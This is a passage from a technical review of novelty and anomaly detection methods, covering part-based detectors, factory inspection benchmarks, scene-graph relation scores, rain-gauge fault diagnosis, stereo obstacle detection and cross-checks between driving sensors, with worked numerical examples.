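Parts can also be learned from pictures instead of taken from a list of words. In *Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Pattern Identification*, Xu-Darme, Girard-Satabin and colleagues (2023) trained small pattern detectors on the features of an existing classifier. Each detector learns to respond strongly at exactly one place in every training picture, and the training also pushes the detectors to pick different patterns. On pictures of cars, one might respond to a wheel and another to a headlight.

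For a new picture, H_i is the strongest response of detector i anywhere in the image. The method converts it into a confidence using the mean μ_i and the spread σ_i of that detector's responses in training:

C_i(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(H_i(x) − μ_i)/σ_i))

A response of average strength gives 0.5, and one two units of spread below average gives 0.12. The familiarity score is the average over four or six detectors. H_i records the strength of the best match but not its location, so the score cannot detect parts in the wrong places.

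Xu-Darme and colleagues trained one classifier on bird species, one on car models and one on Caltech-101, a collection of 101 varied classes. The table shows the AUROC with six pattern detectors shared by all classes, and with MSP.

| Familiar images | Novel images | Patterns | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Cars | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Cars | Birds | 0.998 | 0.976 |
| Birds | Caltech-101 | 0.937 | 0.961 |
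| Caltech-101 | Birds | 0.717 | 0.872 |
| Caltech-101 | Cars | 0.410 | 0.853 |

Patterns work well when every familiar picture shows the same kind of object, because such objects share parts. All cars have wheels, for example. Patterns fail on Caltech-101, where few of them recur across all the classes. Learning separate patterns for each class raised the last value to 0.670, still far below MSP. Caltech-101 also contains some birds and cars, so these pictures were not entirely novel, but that was equally true for MSP. The road camera's three classes would probably fall between these cases, since cars, trucks and bicycles all have wheels but share little else.

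The patterns' score also changed in odd ways when the pictures were altered. Blurring the birds raised the score with one network design and lowered it, as expected, with another. Rotating pictures of cars lowered the score at first, but it partly recovered once the cars were upside down. An upside-down car still has wheels and windows, and the score does not account for where they are.

The advantage of this method is that the software can display the region that produced each detector's response next to the matching region of a training picture. In one case, detectors trained on cars responded to similar-looking parts of a motorcycle. An engineer reviewing missed novelties would learn more from seeing the paired regions than from a single high score.

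### Concepts, prototypes and part graphs

Some newer methods describe pictures using concepts, which can be parts but also colours, textures or whole objects. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents features as a combination of a few units from a large set, and researchers can often label a unit with a concept. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses one to detect novelty in the features of a vision transformer.

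A language model judged whether the active concepts matched the contents of 600 pictures: 200 familiar, 200 with a semantic shift and 200 with a covariate shift. The concepts matched the familiar pictures more often than those in either shifted group, especially in the network's later layers. This could help an engineer understand an alarm, since concepts that do not fit the picture suggest that the network has misread it. But agreement fell for both kinds of shift, so low agreement alone would not distinguish a horse from a cyclist in fog. The detector's own score is another similarity score, computed between sets of active units, and does not use this agreement.

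Prototype models explain a decision by pointing to stored examples or typical parts. Few of them recognise when nothing matches, though they seem well suited to it. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found that only four of its 101 core studies explicitly detect or reject unknown inputs. When an image shows an unfamiliar disease or comes from an unfamiliar scanner, a typical model either matches it to an unrelated prototype or gives every class a low similarity.

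Some models build their prototypes from the test image itself to adapt to it. According to the survey, abnormal tissue can then become part of the "normal" prototypes, which hides the tissue the model should find. It is not yet known whether such models can reject unknown inputs and still give good explanations.

Parts are easier to check in engineering drawings, because a legend defines exactly which lines and shapes make up each symbol and how they connect. In *Struct2Det*, Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) turned these definitions into graphs, with a node for each part and a link for each relation, and used them to find symbols for which a detector had only a few training examples. They point out that a class score can stay high even when the one part that distinguishes two symbols is missing.

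One system for recognizing symbols in drawings first finds candidate symbols, then compares each uncertain candidate with the parts of its most likely classes. For classes with few examples, it raised average precision, a combined measure of finding and naming symbols correctly, by 6.0 points on one set of drawings and 9.7 on another, compared with the best earlier method.

The system uses parts to choose between known classes and cannot reject them all, so it is not a novelty detector. It looks for parts that support a class but does not check that every part is present or verify all the spatial relations. It also corrects a candidate only if the top two classes have close scores. If the road camera saved time in the same way, by checking parts only for uncertain objects, it would skip the mattress, which the classifier labels a car with 99% confidence.

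## Checking which objects appear together and where

If a cyclist rides along the roof of a truck, both objects are familiar and complete, so a check of each object's parts would accept them. Their combination is novel, and a detector can find that only by comparing the objects with each other.

Checks of which objects appear together and where are easiest to study in factory inspection, because a correct product has fixed contents. In 2022 the machine-vision company MVTec published MVTec LOCO AD, a dataset of 3,644 photographs of five products. A correct screw bag holds exactly two washers, two nuts, one long screw and one short screw. A correct box of pushpins has one pin in each compartment. Detectors train only on correct products, and the test pictures include bags with two long screws and no short one, boxes with an empty compartment, and bottles of orange juice with a cherry label.

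The dataset's creators call such faults "logical anomalies" and use "structural anomalies" for dents, scratches and dirt. These names are confusing because structural checks, which test how things fit together, are meant for the "logical" group. "Arrangement faults" and "surface faults" are clearer. The boundary between the two groups also varies between benchmarks. In the creators' toy example, a patch of the wrong colour on a black circle is a surface fault, but *M3-AD* (2026), another inspection benchmark, lists wrong colours among the logical anomalies.

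### Why comparing patches misses a missing washer

Many inspection methods cut a picture into small patches and compare the features of each with patches stored from normal pictures. The least familiar patch determines the score:

S_patch(x) = −max_p min_m ‖f_p − m‖

where f_p holds the features of patch p and m ranges over the stored patches. A scratch produces a patch unlike any stored one, so the score drops. A missing washer leaves only a patch of empty bag, and normal pictures contain plenty of those. As *Revisiting Deep Feature Reconstruction for Logical and Structural Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2024) explains, every patch still counts as normal, and only the combination is wrong.

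Logit scores have the opposite weakness, because a logit falls when familiar features are absent, while S_patch falls only when something unfamiliar is present.

Larger patches help when the items lie close together, because two pins in one compartment can fit inside a single patch, which then looks unusual. But washers can lie anywhere in a bag, so one patch may not contain them all. The dataset's creators built a detector that also compresses the whole picture into 32 numbers, from which it reproduces normal arrangements better than faulty ones. This detector improved detection of arrangement faults, but it could still miss an extra washer in a screw bag.

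### Segmenting and counting components

The alternative is to find the components first. ComAD, the method in *Component-aware anomaly detection framework for adjustable and logical industrial visual inspection* (2023), divides an image into types of component by grouping similar features, then counts the components of each type using connected regions and clusters. This grouping can fail when different components look alike.

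Kim, An and colleagues (2023) therefore had people outline the components in a few pictures. Their method, PSAD, described in *Few Shot Part Segmentation Reveals Compositional Logic for Industrial Anomaly Detection*, trains a network on these pictures and on unlabelled normal ones. It penalises the network when the number of pixels assigned to a component differs from the number in a labelled picture, which works because correct products have nearly the same contents. A component's class can depend on its location, so pushpins in different compartments can belong to different classes.

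PSAD then compares each new picture with normal ones by the share of pixels each component covers, by the average features of each component, and by patches. It divides each of the three resulting distances by the largest such distance among the normal pictures, then adds the results.

Suppose washers normally cover 4% of the picture and one of the two is missing. The washer share falls to 2% and the background share rises by 2 points, so the squared distance from a normal picture is 0.02² + 0.02² = 0.0008. If every normal picture is within 0.0002 of its nearest neighbour, the scaled value is 4, which is a clear alarm.

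However, a pixel share is only a substitute for a count. One washer with twice the area would give the same share as two ordinary ones. Swapping two components leaves the shares unchanged, unless the components' classes depend on location.

*CSAD* (2024) computes the shares separately within regions of the picture, which preserves rough positions. Small regions work well for splicing connectors, whose parts have strict positions, but may worsen results on screw bags, whose contents move about, so developers need to know the product to choose the region size. CSAD's automatic grouping also discarded the fruit icons on the juice bottles, because no single icon appeared in more than half of the training pictures.

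*SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) uses the whole map of components instead of a summary. During training, it edits normal maps by erasing a component or inserting one from another picture. One network learns to restore the original map, and a second learns to mark the differences between the edited and restored versions. Given the map of a new product, the first network should return it nearly unchanged if it is correct, but alter it if it shows two long screws.

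The table gives AUROC on MVTec LOCO AD, as Fučka and colleagues report it. The first two methods do not segment components.

| Method | Arrangement faults, all products | Arrangement faults, screw bag | Surface faults, all products |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRÆM (2021) | 0.720 | 0.562 | 0.876 |
| EfficientAD (2024) | 0.868 | 0.581 | 0.947 |
| ComAD with patch comparison (2023) | 0.894 | 0.885 | 0.909 |
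| PSAD (2023), some hand-labelled maps | 0.981 | 0.993 | 0.916 |
| CSAD (2024), tuned for each product | 0.967 | 0.999 | 0.940 |
| SALAD (2025) | 0.965 | 0.939 | 0.957 |
| SALAD with PSAD's maps | 0.987 | 0.986 | 0.958 |

The screw bag gives the strongest evidence for segmenting components. The first two methods, which don't segment components, did little better than guessing on it, while every method that does reached at least 0.885. SALAD also did much better than EfficientAD over all five products. If the scores for correct and faulty products followed normal curves of equal spread, a threshold that flagged 5% of correct products would miss about 53% of arrangement faults with EfficientAD and 18% with SALAD.

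Some of that improvement comes from other parts of SALAD. Removing only the networks that check the component map lowered its AUROC on arrangement faults from 0.965 to 0.930. Replacing its automatic maps with PSAD's raised the AUROC to 0.987, so accurate segmentation matters nearly as much as the check that follows it.

### Written rules and changed conditions

*SGDB* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) checks pictures against explicit rules. People write the rules about counts, such as "two bolts", and the software uses normal pictures to set acceptable ranges for lengths and positions. It identifies objects and measures them in separate steps, because a network can recognise a screw correctly and still misjudge its length.

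For each rule j, the software calculates how far the picture breaks the rule and how rarely normal pictures break it by as much. A rarer violation gives a larger value z_j. The anomaly score is

max_j z_j + 0.01 Σ_j z_j

so one badly broken rule can raise an alarm however well the product meets the others. CoOD's sum of parts and arrangement scores lacks this safeguard.

The alarms are also easy to explain. For one bag, the software reported that a screw measured 428 pixels, outside the allowed range of 196 to 363. Across 5,725 alarms, it needed an average of only 1.006 rules to explain each one. When the software recognises an object but cannot measure it, it still counts the object and marks the measurement as unavailable. A similar record would help the road camera distinguish a hidden wheel from a missing one.

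Ji and colleagues also tested other methods on VID-AD, a newer dataset with ten kinds of scene photographed under five conditions, including blur. The table gives their AUROC scores. Qwen3-VL-8B is a general model for images and text.

| Method | MVTec LOCO AD, arrangement faults | VID-AD |
|---|---|---|
| ComAD | 0.868 | 0.836 |
| SALAD | 0.964 | 0.697 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.742 | 0.884 |
| SGDB | 0.982 | 0.936 |

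SALAD lost most of its advantage on the new dataset, and on one scene, a set of balls, it scored 0.238, far worse than guessing. ComAD held up better, although it used a different segmentation network there. SGDB did best on both datasets, but with much more human help. People wrote its rules and annotated the components in all 1,330 MVTec pictures used to train and tune it. Its developers also inspected the public test sets while building it, so its lead of less than two points over SALAD on MVTec LOCO AD is weak evidence.

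False alarm rates differed more between the two datasets than AUROC did. Ji and colleagues set each threshold at the 95th percentile of scores for held-out normal pictures. SGDB flagged 1.43% of normal pictures on MVTec LOCO AD and 11.36% on VID-AD. Much of the VID-AD rate probably comes from having only ten held-out pictures per task, which made the threshold the highest of the ten scores. By the ranking argument behind conformal p-values, an eleventh normal picture has up to a 1 in 11 chance (9%) of scoring above that threshold. A factory could reduce false alarms by photographing more correct products.

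Written rules also have gaps. In one faulty picture of cookies and dishes, SGDB marked every count as correct and reported no deviation. Either it misread the picture or no rule covered the fault.

Language models might avoid writing rules by hand. *LogicAD* (2025) uses a vision-language model to describe a picture and an automated theorem prover to check the description, and it needs only one normal example. In the comparison by Fučka and colleagues, its AUROC over both kinds of fault was 0.860, against 0.961 for SALAD. Vision-language models are weak at counting. Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.996 on VID-AD's dishes but only 0.553 on screw bags. *AnomalyClaw* (2026) reports that these models do not reliably count small, similar objects. Asking a model to list the components raised accuracy from 55% to 60% on 20 pictures, which is one more correct picture.

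### Scoring relations in a scene

A street has no fixed list of parts, since any number of cyclists may pass, but its objects still have typical relations to each other, which a scene graph can record. In *Unveiling the Unknown*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) define a scene graph as a set of objects and a set of triples, each consisting of an object, a relation and a second object, such as (cyclist, on, road). Relations have a direction, so N objects form N(N − 1) ordered pairs, or 90 pairs for ten objects. Software often keeps only the most likely relations.

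A simple familiarity score for a triple uses counts from familiar scenes. If n(s, r, o) is the number of times objects of classes s and o had relation r, n(s, o) is the total for that pair of classes, and R is the number of possible relations, then

S(s, r, o) = log [(n(s, r, o) + ε) / (n(s, o) + εR)]

The small constant ε gives a relation that never occurred a nonzero probability. Suppose the road camera's familiar recordings contain 1,000 related cyclist–truck pairs, with four possible relations and ε = 1.

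| Triple | Count | Probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (cyclist, beside, truck) | 600 | 0.599 | −0.51 |
| (cyclist, behind, truck) | 300 | 0.300 | −1.20 |
| (cyclist, in front of, truck) | 100 | 0.101 | −2.30 |
| (cyclist, on, truck) | 0 | 0.001 | −6.91 |

A threshold of −5 would flag the cyclist on the truck's roof and accept the other three triples, although every object in all four is familiar.

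The score is less useful for pairs with little data. If the recordings contain only two pairs of some other classes, a relation that never occurred between them has a probability of 1/6 and a score of −1.79, so it would look more familiar than a cyclist in front of a truck. The software could also penalise rare pairs, but it would then flag many harmless ones. Developers need to decide separately what to do when the counts are too small to support a judgement.

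### Objects out of context

To test how context affects recognition, Bomatter and colleagues (2021) generated indoor scenes in which familiar objects appeared among objects they rarely occur with, hung in the air or were the wrong size. They compared how well people and networks recognised the familiar objects. Their aim was recognition despite an odd context, whereas a novelty detector has to report that the context is odd.

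To detect out-of-place objects, Acharya and colleagues (2022) added them to ordinary photographs and built a network that uses two graphs. One learns about each object from its neighbours, and the other explicitly represents contextual cues, including which objects occur together, their relative sizes and their positions. The network flags objects that conflict with these cues. Editing photographs makes it easy to produce many examples, but an inserted object may have unnatural edges or lighting, and a detector could learn to respond to those instead of the context.

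In a demonstration reported in *Seeing Fast and Slow* (2026), researchers told a real robot to look for things that seemed "out of place and suspicious". The software turned this into a search for "suspicious objects" and used CLIP to find the best match in its scene graph. A vision-language model then described the surroundings, and a language model confirmed a bag as the target.

This shows that a robot can act on such an instruction, but not how often it would miss an object or raise a false alarm. The search also began with objects that resembled the words "suspicious objects" rather than with unlikely relations, so an ordinary chair in the middle of a doorway might never become a candidate.

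### How context can hide novelty

Context helps a network recognise objects, but it can also make a novelty detector fail. *A Differentiable 3D Scene Graph Metric via Contextual Hellinger Triplet Geometry* (Jun, Choi and Kang, 2026) presents a method for training networks that build scene graphs from 3D scans of rooms. The method counts which objects and relations occur together in the training data and treats labels with similar contexts as similar, so the network learns to prefer labels that fit the rest of the scene.

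One scan showed a kitchen with a counter, a sink, cabinets and an object labelled "commode". The network classified the commode as a "kitchen cabinet" and replaced the relations "front" and "right" with the vaguer "close by". Jun and colleagues attribute this to the preference for consistency, which can favour common labels over rare ones.

Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. If appearance and context provide independent evidence about a label, then

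P(label | appearance, context) ∝ P(appearance | label) · P(label | context)

Suppose the object's appearance favours "commode" over "kitchen cabinet" by 4 to 1, but the kitchen favours the cabinet by 50 to 1. Together they favour the cabinet by 12.5 to 1, or about 93%. The scene graph then contains a kitchen cabinet on a kitchen floor, which would get a normal triple score because the label leaves out the evidence for a commode that the check needed.

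The commode is a single example, so it does not show how often this failure happens. The mistake may also be less serious than it sounds, because "commode" can mean a chest of drawers and the dataset has a separate label for toilets. The object may therefore have looked quite like a cabinet.

Removing context altogether would make some objects harder to recognise. In a laundry room, an earlier network mislabelled appliances as an armchair and a bench, while a network trained with the new method still labelled the washing machines correctly. Chen and colleagues also use relations between neighbouring objects to improve recognition of classes missing from the detector's training labels.

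A better design would make one prediction from the object's appearance and another from its surroundings, and compare them before combining them. In the example, appearance alone gives "commode" 80% and the surroundings alone give it about 2%, so a detector could flag the conflict. The system could still use the combined label for other purposes. The appearance features would have to come from a crop that excludes most of the surroundings, because a network that processes the whole picture may already have mixed information from the surroundings into its features for the object.

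### Rare but ordinary relations

The opposite error is to flag a relation only because it is uncommon. A few relations make up most scene-graph data, so networks can score well overall while failing on the rest. Jun and colleagues compared ordinary recall, which counts every example equally, with the average of the recall scores for each relation, so that rare relations count as much as common ones. The table shows how often each network's top-ranked relation was correct on 3DSSG, a dataset of indoor scans.

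| Network | All examples | Average over relations |
|---|---|---|
| SGPN | 86.9% | 32.0% |
| VL-SAT | 89.8% | 54.0% |
| OCRL | 91.3% | 56.3% |
| Jun and colleagues | 90.4% | 56.9% |

Even the best networks were correct about 90% of the time overall but only 57% of the time for an average relation. Mistaking a rare relation for a common one may hide a real novelty, and mistaking an ordinary relation for an impossible one causes a false alarm.

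Even when the labels are correct, counts of rare relations are unreliable. Suppose the road camera also recognises bicycles without riders, and its familiar recordings contain 2,000 related pairs of a bicycle and a car. If three of the bicycles were on a car's rack, the triple (bicycle, on, car) would score −6.22, not far above the cyclist on the truck at −6.91. If the recordings included no bicycle racks, the triple would score −7.60, and the camera would rank a harmless bicycle rack as more novel than a person riding on a truck's roof.

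More data would help with bicycle racks, but some harmless combinations will always be missing from it. Testing many pairs in each scene also makes a false alarm more likely. If a detector tests all 90 ordered pairs among ten objects, and each test has an independent 1% chance of flagging an ordinary relation, about 60% of ordinary scenes will raise an alarm. Limiting this to 5% of scenes requires a false alarm rate of about 0.06% per test. Real relations are not independent, so developers should set the threshold using the lowest triple score in each held-out scene, with separate thresholds for quiet and crowded streets if their scores differ.

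### Where the check is worth using

Checking combinations works best where the rules are stable and a violation nearly always matters. Every correct screw bag has two washers, so a third is a fault even if that fault is new to the detector. The factory also controls the product's position, the camera and the lighting. VID-AD shows that some methods fail easily when the scenes and conditions change, even though the task's rules stay fixed.

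Open streets lack most of these advantages. A toll gate is more like the factory, because the camera is fixed and each lane should contain one vehicle at a time. A second vehicle in the lane or a person standing beside the barrier could reasonably trigger a check.

For driving, testing a few relations that the planner depends on seems better than scoring every triple. In a scene with ten cyclists and vehicles, testing only whether each one rests on the road would take ten tests instead of 90. These tests would still need reliable evidence of where each object is. In a single image, a cyclist on a bridge behind a truck can look much like a cyclist on the truck's roof, and the system would need depth or motion to distinguish them.

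## Checking geometry, motion and agreement between sensors

A rain gauge blocked by dust reads zero, which is also the most common correct reading. No threshold on that reading can detect the fault, because a working gauge on a dry day gives the same number. If nearby gauges collect rain day after day while one stays at zero, that gauge is probably blocked.

*Integrated Novelty Detection Systems* (Tematelewo, 2024) compares several ways of automating this check. The same logic can help the road camera. A check that compares measurements with each other can work without the label that a scene graph needs for every object.

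### Comparing a gauge with its neighbours

Tematelewo used daily rainfall from 81 stations in Oklahoma and 23 in Kenya. The gauges were working, so the study simulated blockages by replacing a station's readings with zeros from a chosen day until the end of the year.

The simplest of the four existing methods, the FZ-filter, takes the median of the neighbours' readings. A day counts as evidence of a blockage if the median is above zero and the gauge reports zero. The software raises an alarm after a set number of such days in a row, ignoring dry days.

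Kernel regression uses a weighted average instead of the median. It predicts the rainfall at gauge i from the readings x_j of the other gauges:

x̂_i = Σ_j κ_ij x_j / Σ_j κ_ij, with κ_ij = exp(−d_ij² / 2ℓ²)

where d_ij is the distance between two gauges and ℓ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. If ℓ is 60 km, a gauge 60 km away has a weight of 0.61 and one 120 km away has 0.14. Days with a large gap between prediction and reading count as evidence.

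The joint Gaussian method learns from past data how the rain gauges vary together, then predicts each gauge's reading from all the others. The conditional mixture model estimates the chance of rain at a gauge and then the likely amount, using at most five neighbouring gauges within 100 km.

The table gives the shortest average delay, in days, between a blockage and the first alarm. It covers only settings where at most 5% of blocked gauges were missed and at most 20% of alarms were false.

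| Method | Oklahoma, 5% of gauges blocked | Oklahoma, 20% blocked | Kenya, 5% blocked | Kenya, 20% blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FZ-filter | 50 | 55 | 130 | none qualified |
| Kernel regression | 16 | 15 | 70 | 60 |
| Joint Gaussian | 16 | 12 | 75 | 62 |
| Conditional mixture | 10 | 12 | 20 | 30 |

Blocked gauges take longer to detect in Kenya partly because rain there is less frequent and more local, and a blockage can be detected only when neighbouring gauges collect rain. The delay of 20 to 30 days is still much shorter than the 90 days that the Kenyan stations' network needs for its quarterly check against satellite data.

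Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms. With 5% of the Oklahoma gauges blocked, 50% of kernel regression's alarms were false at an average delay of 15 days, but only 3% at 30 days.

The conditional mixture model is the fastest in most of these tests, but it needs about a year of past data and a reading from every neighbour it uses. The network that includes the Kenyan stations has run it since 2019. About half of that network's stations lack enough past data, and on a typical day missing readings prevent more than half of the models from running.

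### When neighbouring gauges fail together

A dust storm can block several gauges at once. If three of a gauge's five neighbours are blocked and report zero, and the other two report 8 and 12 mm, the median is zero, so the FZ-filter treats the day as dry. The other methods also check each gauge separately against its neighbours, assuming the neighbours work, so a blocked gauge surrounded by blocked gauges can look normal.

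Consistency-based diagnosis checks all of a system's readings together against a description of how the system behaves when it works. It looks for the smallest set of components that, if assumed faulty, would remove every contradiction between the readings and the description. Many diagnostic methods start from a list of known faults and their symptoms, but this one needs only the description, so it can find faults that nobody listed in advance.

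A simplified version of an example from the thesis has five gauges. A and B report zero, while C, D and E report rain. Suppose working neighbours should agree on whether it rained, and the neighbouring pairs are A–B, A–C, A–E and B–D. A and B agree, so comparing them reveals no fault. The other three pairs disagree, so each must contain a faulty gauge. No single faulty gauge would explain all three disagreements, but faults in both A and B would, as would faults in both A and D. A and B are more likely to be the faulty pair, because a blocked gauge reports zero and D reports rain.

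Tematelewo first tried a strict version that labels each gauge as working or faulty, but found no setting that met the limits for clusters surrounded by working gauges. Two softer versions give each gauge a trust value θ, which starts at 1. They predict every reading from the others, reduce trust in gauges whose readings fit poorly, and repeat. In the kernel regression version, each neighbour's weight becomes θ_j κ_ij.

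Suppose a gauge has four equally close neighbours. Three are blocked and report zero, and the fourth reports 12 mm. The first prediction for the gauge is their average, 3 mm. If trust in the blocked neighbours falls to 0.6, the prediction rises to 12/(1 + 3 × 0.6), or 4.3 mm, which makes a reading of zero from the gauge itself more suspicious. With the settings in the thesis, the published procedure cannot reduce trust below 0.6, so blocked gauges keep more than half their influence.

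The table shows average delays in days for clusters of blocked gauges in Oklahoma surrounded by working gauges. Here the missed alarm rate is 5% and the false alarm rate is at most 20%.

| Method | 2 gauges | 4 gauges | 6 gauges | 8 gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional mixture | 50 | 37 | none qualified | none qualified |
| Kernel regression | 84 | 88 | 77 | 74 |
| Kernel regression with trust values | 56 | 73 | 53 | 35 |
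| Joint Gaussian | 68 | 76 | 60 | 54 |
| Joint Gaussian with trust values | 71 | 48 | 47 | 42 |

The conditional mixture model does well on small clusters but fails on large ones, because its five neighbours may all be blocked. Trust values shorten the delay in nearly every case, most clearly for large clusters. Tematelewo therefore recommends running the conditional mixture model alongside both trust-based methods.

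The false alarm limit is ambiguous because the thesis defines the rate in two ways. One chapter defines it as the share of alarms that are false, and the next as the share of working gauges that get a false alarm. If 12 of 81 gauges are blocked, and the software finds them all but also raises alarms at 14 working gauges, the rate is 54% by the first definition and 20% by the second. Both chapters print the same delays for the older methods on clusters, so it is unclear which definition was used for those delays.

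Clusters of faulty sensors at the edge of a network are harder to find because they have working neighbours on only one side. Joint reasoning can discount faulty neighbours, but it still needs working ones nearby. In Kenya, the joint Gaussian method with trust values took 44 days to find an edge cluster of two and 74 days to find one of three. No method met the limits for edge clusters of four or five.

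### Testing whether something rises from the road

A vehicle can get a second measurement of the same scene from a stereo camera, which is a pair of cameras mounted side by side. An object appears at slightly different horizontal positions in the two images, and this difference, called the disparity, is

d = f B / Z

where f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the object. With a focal length of 2,300 pixels and cameras 21 cm apart, an object 30 m away has a disparity of 16 pixels, and one 60 m away has 8. This would easily distinguish a cyclist on the roof of a truck 30 m ahead from a cyclist on a bridge 60 m ahead.

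Depth measurements would also distinguish the life-size photograph of a cyclist on the back of a van from a real cyclist, because every point on the photograph lies in the same plane as the van's rear door.

In *Lost and Found*, Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues (2016) used a stereo camera with these dimensions to find lost cargo and other small obstacles on roads. Their dataset has 2,104 annotated images with 37 types of obstacle, including a pallet and a football. Their method tests whether each small patch of the image fits better as road or as an upright surface. Disparity falls from the bottom to the top of a road patch, because the upper rows are further away, but stays nearly constant on an upright surface.

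The software fits both explanations and uses each to predict one camera's image from the other camera's. It flags an obstacle if the upright explanation fits better by more than a set amount. This is still a threshold, but it applies to how well two shapes fit rather than to similarity with known objects, so the obstacle can belong to any class.

The two explanations differ very little for low or distant objects. If the camera is 1.2 m above the road, an object 5 cm high covers about six rows of pixels at 20 m, and its top differs in disparity from the road behind it by about one pixel. At 40 m it covers three rows and the difference is half a pixel.

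Pinggera and colleagues detected objects as low as 5 cm at 20 m with few false alarms. A car that reacts in one second and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within 20 m only if it is travelling at 38 km/h or less.

*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) extended the range by adding a neural network that labels each pixel as free road, unexpected obstacle or background. The network can use context, such as the road that usually surrounds a small obstacle. The combined system detected over 90% of obstacles up to 50 m away, a distance within which the same car could stop from 69 km/h. These results are ten years old, so they are better evidence of how the approach works than of what current systems can do.

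The system combines three probabilities that an obstacle is present: p₁ from the network, p₂ from the test of the two explanations and p₃ from a simpler check of the disparities. With a prior probability π₀, the result is

p = π₀ p₁p₂p₃ / [π₀ p₁p₂p₃ + (1 − π₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)]

If the three values are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5, the formula gives 0.86 with a prior of 0.5 and 0.06 with a prior of 0.01. Ramos and colleagues chose 0.5 to favour detecting obstacles, although their data suggested a value below 0.01, so the result is closer to a cautious score than to a true probability. The formula also treats the three values as independent, but they come from the same pair of cameras, so a dirty lens could affect them all.

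The geometric test detects obstacles that rise above the road, whether or not they are novel, so it cannot distinguish a cyclist from a horse. It helps most when it finds an obstacle that the object detector has missed. The planner could then avoid a mattress, for example, even if the camera's software had not detected it as an object.

The test also needs visible texture to match the two images, so it may give no result on a smooth, plain surface. Pinggera and colleagues treated objects lower than 5 cm as harmless and left them out of their results. Ignoring such low objects avoids braking for a flat piece of wood, but it also means missing a thin sheet of metal or a patch of oil, which can be dangerous.

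Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, so it does not need to match two images. In 2016, Pinggera and colleagues described such sensors as accurate but expensive and low in resolution. Low resolution can make an object only 5 cm high hard to detect.

### Following an object over time

A perception system can also compare successive images. A detected object should not vanish while it is still in view, jump several metres between images or keep changing class. One published rule, for example, requires an object classified as a cyclist with a probability above 0.7 to remain a cyclist with a probability above 0.6 for the next five images.

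Changes in an object's assigned class can do more harm than a wrong label. In 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's perception system kept changing the pedestrian's class and lost her motion history when it did so. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) note in *Monitoring of Perception Systems* that the Board also found that an inadequate safety culture contributed to the crash.

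A longer position history makes speed estimates more accurate. If a system measures a pedestrian's position with a typical error of 0.2 m, two positions taken 0.1 seconds apart give her speed with a typical error of 2.8 m/s, which is twice walking pace. With two positions taken 2 seconds apart, the error falls to 0.14 m/s. A system that discards her earlier positions each time it changes her class may never detect that she is crossing the road.

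Developers can prevent this by storing an object's motion separately from its label. The system can then predict where an unknown object is going, and changes in the label become a useful sign that the classifier may not have been trained on that kind of object.

A changing label suggests an error more strongly than a steady label suggests a correct classification. A check that only requires the label to stay the same would accept a horse that the network labels a cyclist in every image.

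### Comparing detectors with each other

A vehicle with several sensors can compare what each one detects. Antonante and colleagues built a monitor for Baidu's Apollo driving software, which has separate obstacle detectors for camera, lidar and radar, and a fourth module that combines their results. For each pair of modules, the monitor applies three tests within the area that both cover:

- both modules report the same number of obstacles;
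- the positions of matching obstacles differ by less than 2.5 m;
- matching obstacles have the same class.

With six pairs, this makes 18 tests. A failed test shows that something is wrong but not which module is at fault. To find out, one version of the monitor looks for the smallest set of faults that explains the failed tests, much as in the rain gauge diagnosis.

A system with a camera, lidar and radar can compare each sensor with the other two. If only the camera is wrong, it disagrees with the lidar and radar, which agree with each other, so the camera must be at fault. If the camera and lidar make the same mistake, they agree with each other and disagree with the radar. Assuming the fewest faulty sensors then leads to the wrong conclusion that the radar is at fault.

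Antonante and colleagues prove how many simultaneous faults a set of tests is guaranteed to locate correctly. The guarantee depends on how reliable the tests are. Their system has 16 possible faults. Each of its four modules can be faulty, and each module's output can have a wrong detection, position or class.

| Assumption about each test | Faults it can always locate |
|---|---|
| It fails whenever anything it covers is faulty | up to 5 |
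| It may pass if everything it covers is faulty | up to 3 |
| It may pass whatever is faulty | none |

The first assumption is unrealistic because two classifiers trained on similar data can give the same wrong label. In their experiments, the version that looks for the smallest set of faults used the last assumption, so it had no such guarantee.

A second result limits the average number of wrong diagnoses instead. With a probability of at least 1 − δ, the expected number of mistakes is no more than

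average mistakes in n test samples + N √(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where N is the number of possible faults. For 16 faults, 165 samples and 95% confidence, the second term is about 1.7 mistakes. The proof requires independent samples from the same conditions that the vehicle will meet in use. Samples taken 0.3 seconds apart in one drive, as in these experiments, are unlikely to be independent, and a truly new situation breaks the second requirement.

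The researchers tested the monitor in a simulator, in ten scenarios that included a hidden pedestrian, a cyclist and an overturned truck. The best version learned from examples how often each test raises a false alarm or misses a fault. It correctly judged 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent. Adding comparisons with the previous moment raised this only to 93.6%.

Raising an alarm whenever any test failed was just as good as the learned version at detecting whether any output was wrong (89.1% accuracy versus 88.5%). A planner that only needs to know when to slow down may not need the more elaborate diagnosis, which is more useful to engineers looking for the faulty module.

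### When sensors agree and are wrong

The researchers also simulated a deer crossing the road, which was not in the monitor's training data. The radar detected the deer but the camera's software did not, so their obstacle counts differed. The monitor raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision, and the car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms. The monitor only raised alarms and did not control the brakes.

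As the car got closer, the deer left the radar's field of view and entered the lidar's. For a few metres, neither the camera's software nor the lidar's detected it. Both reported the same number of obstacles, so the tests passed and the alarm stopped. As with the clustered rain gauges, two sources can agree even when both are wrong.

As with checks of an object's parts, the benefit of a second sensor depends on whether its errors are independent of the first's. If camera and lidar detectors each miss 10% of deer, the share missed by both is 1% if their errors are independent and 10% if they miss the same deer. Developers therefore need to measure how often two detectors miss the same object, especially if they trained both on similar data.

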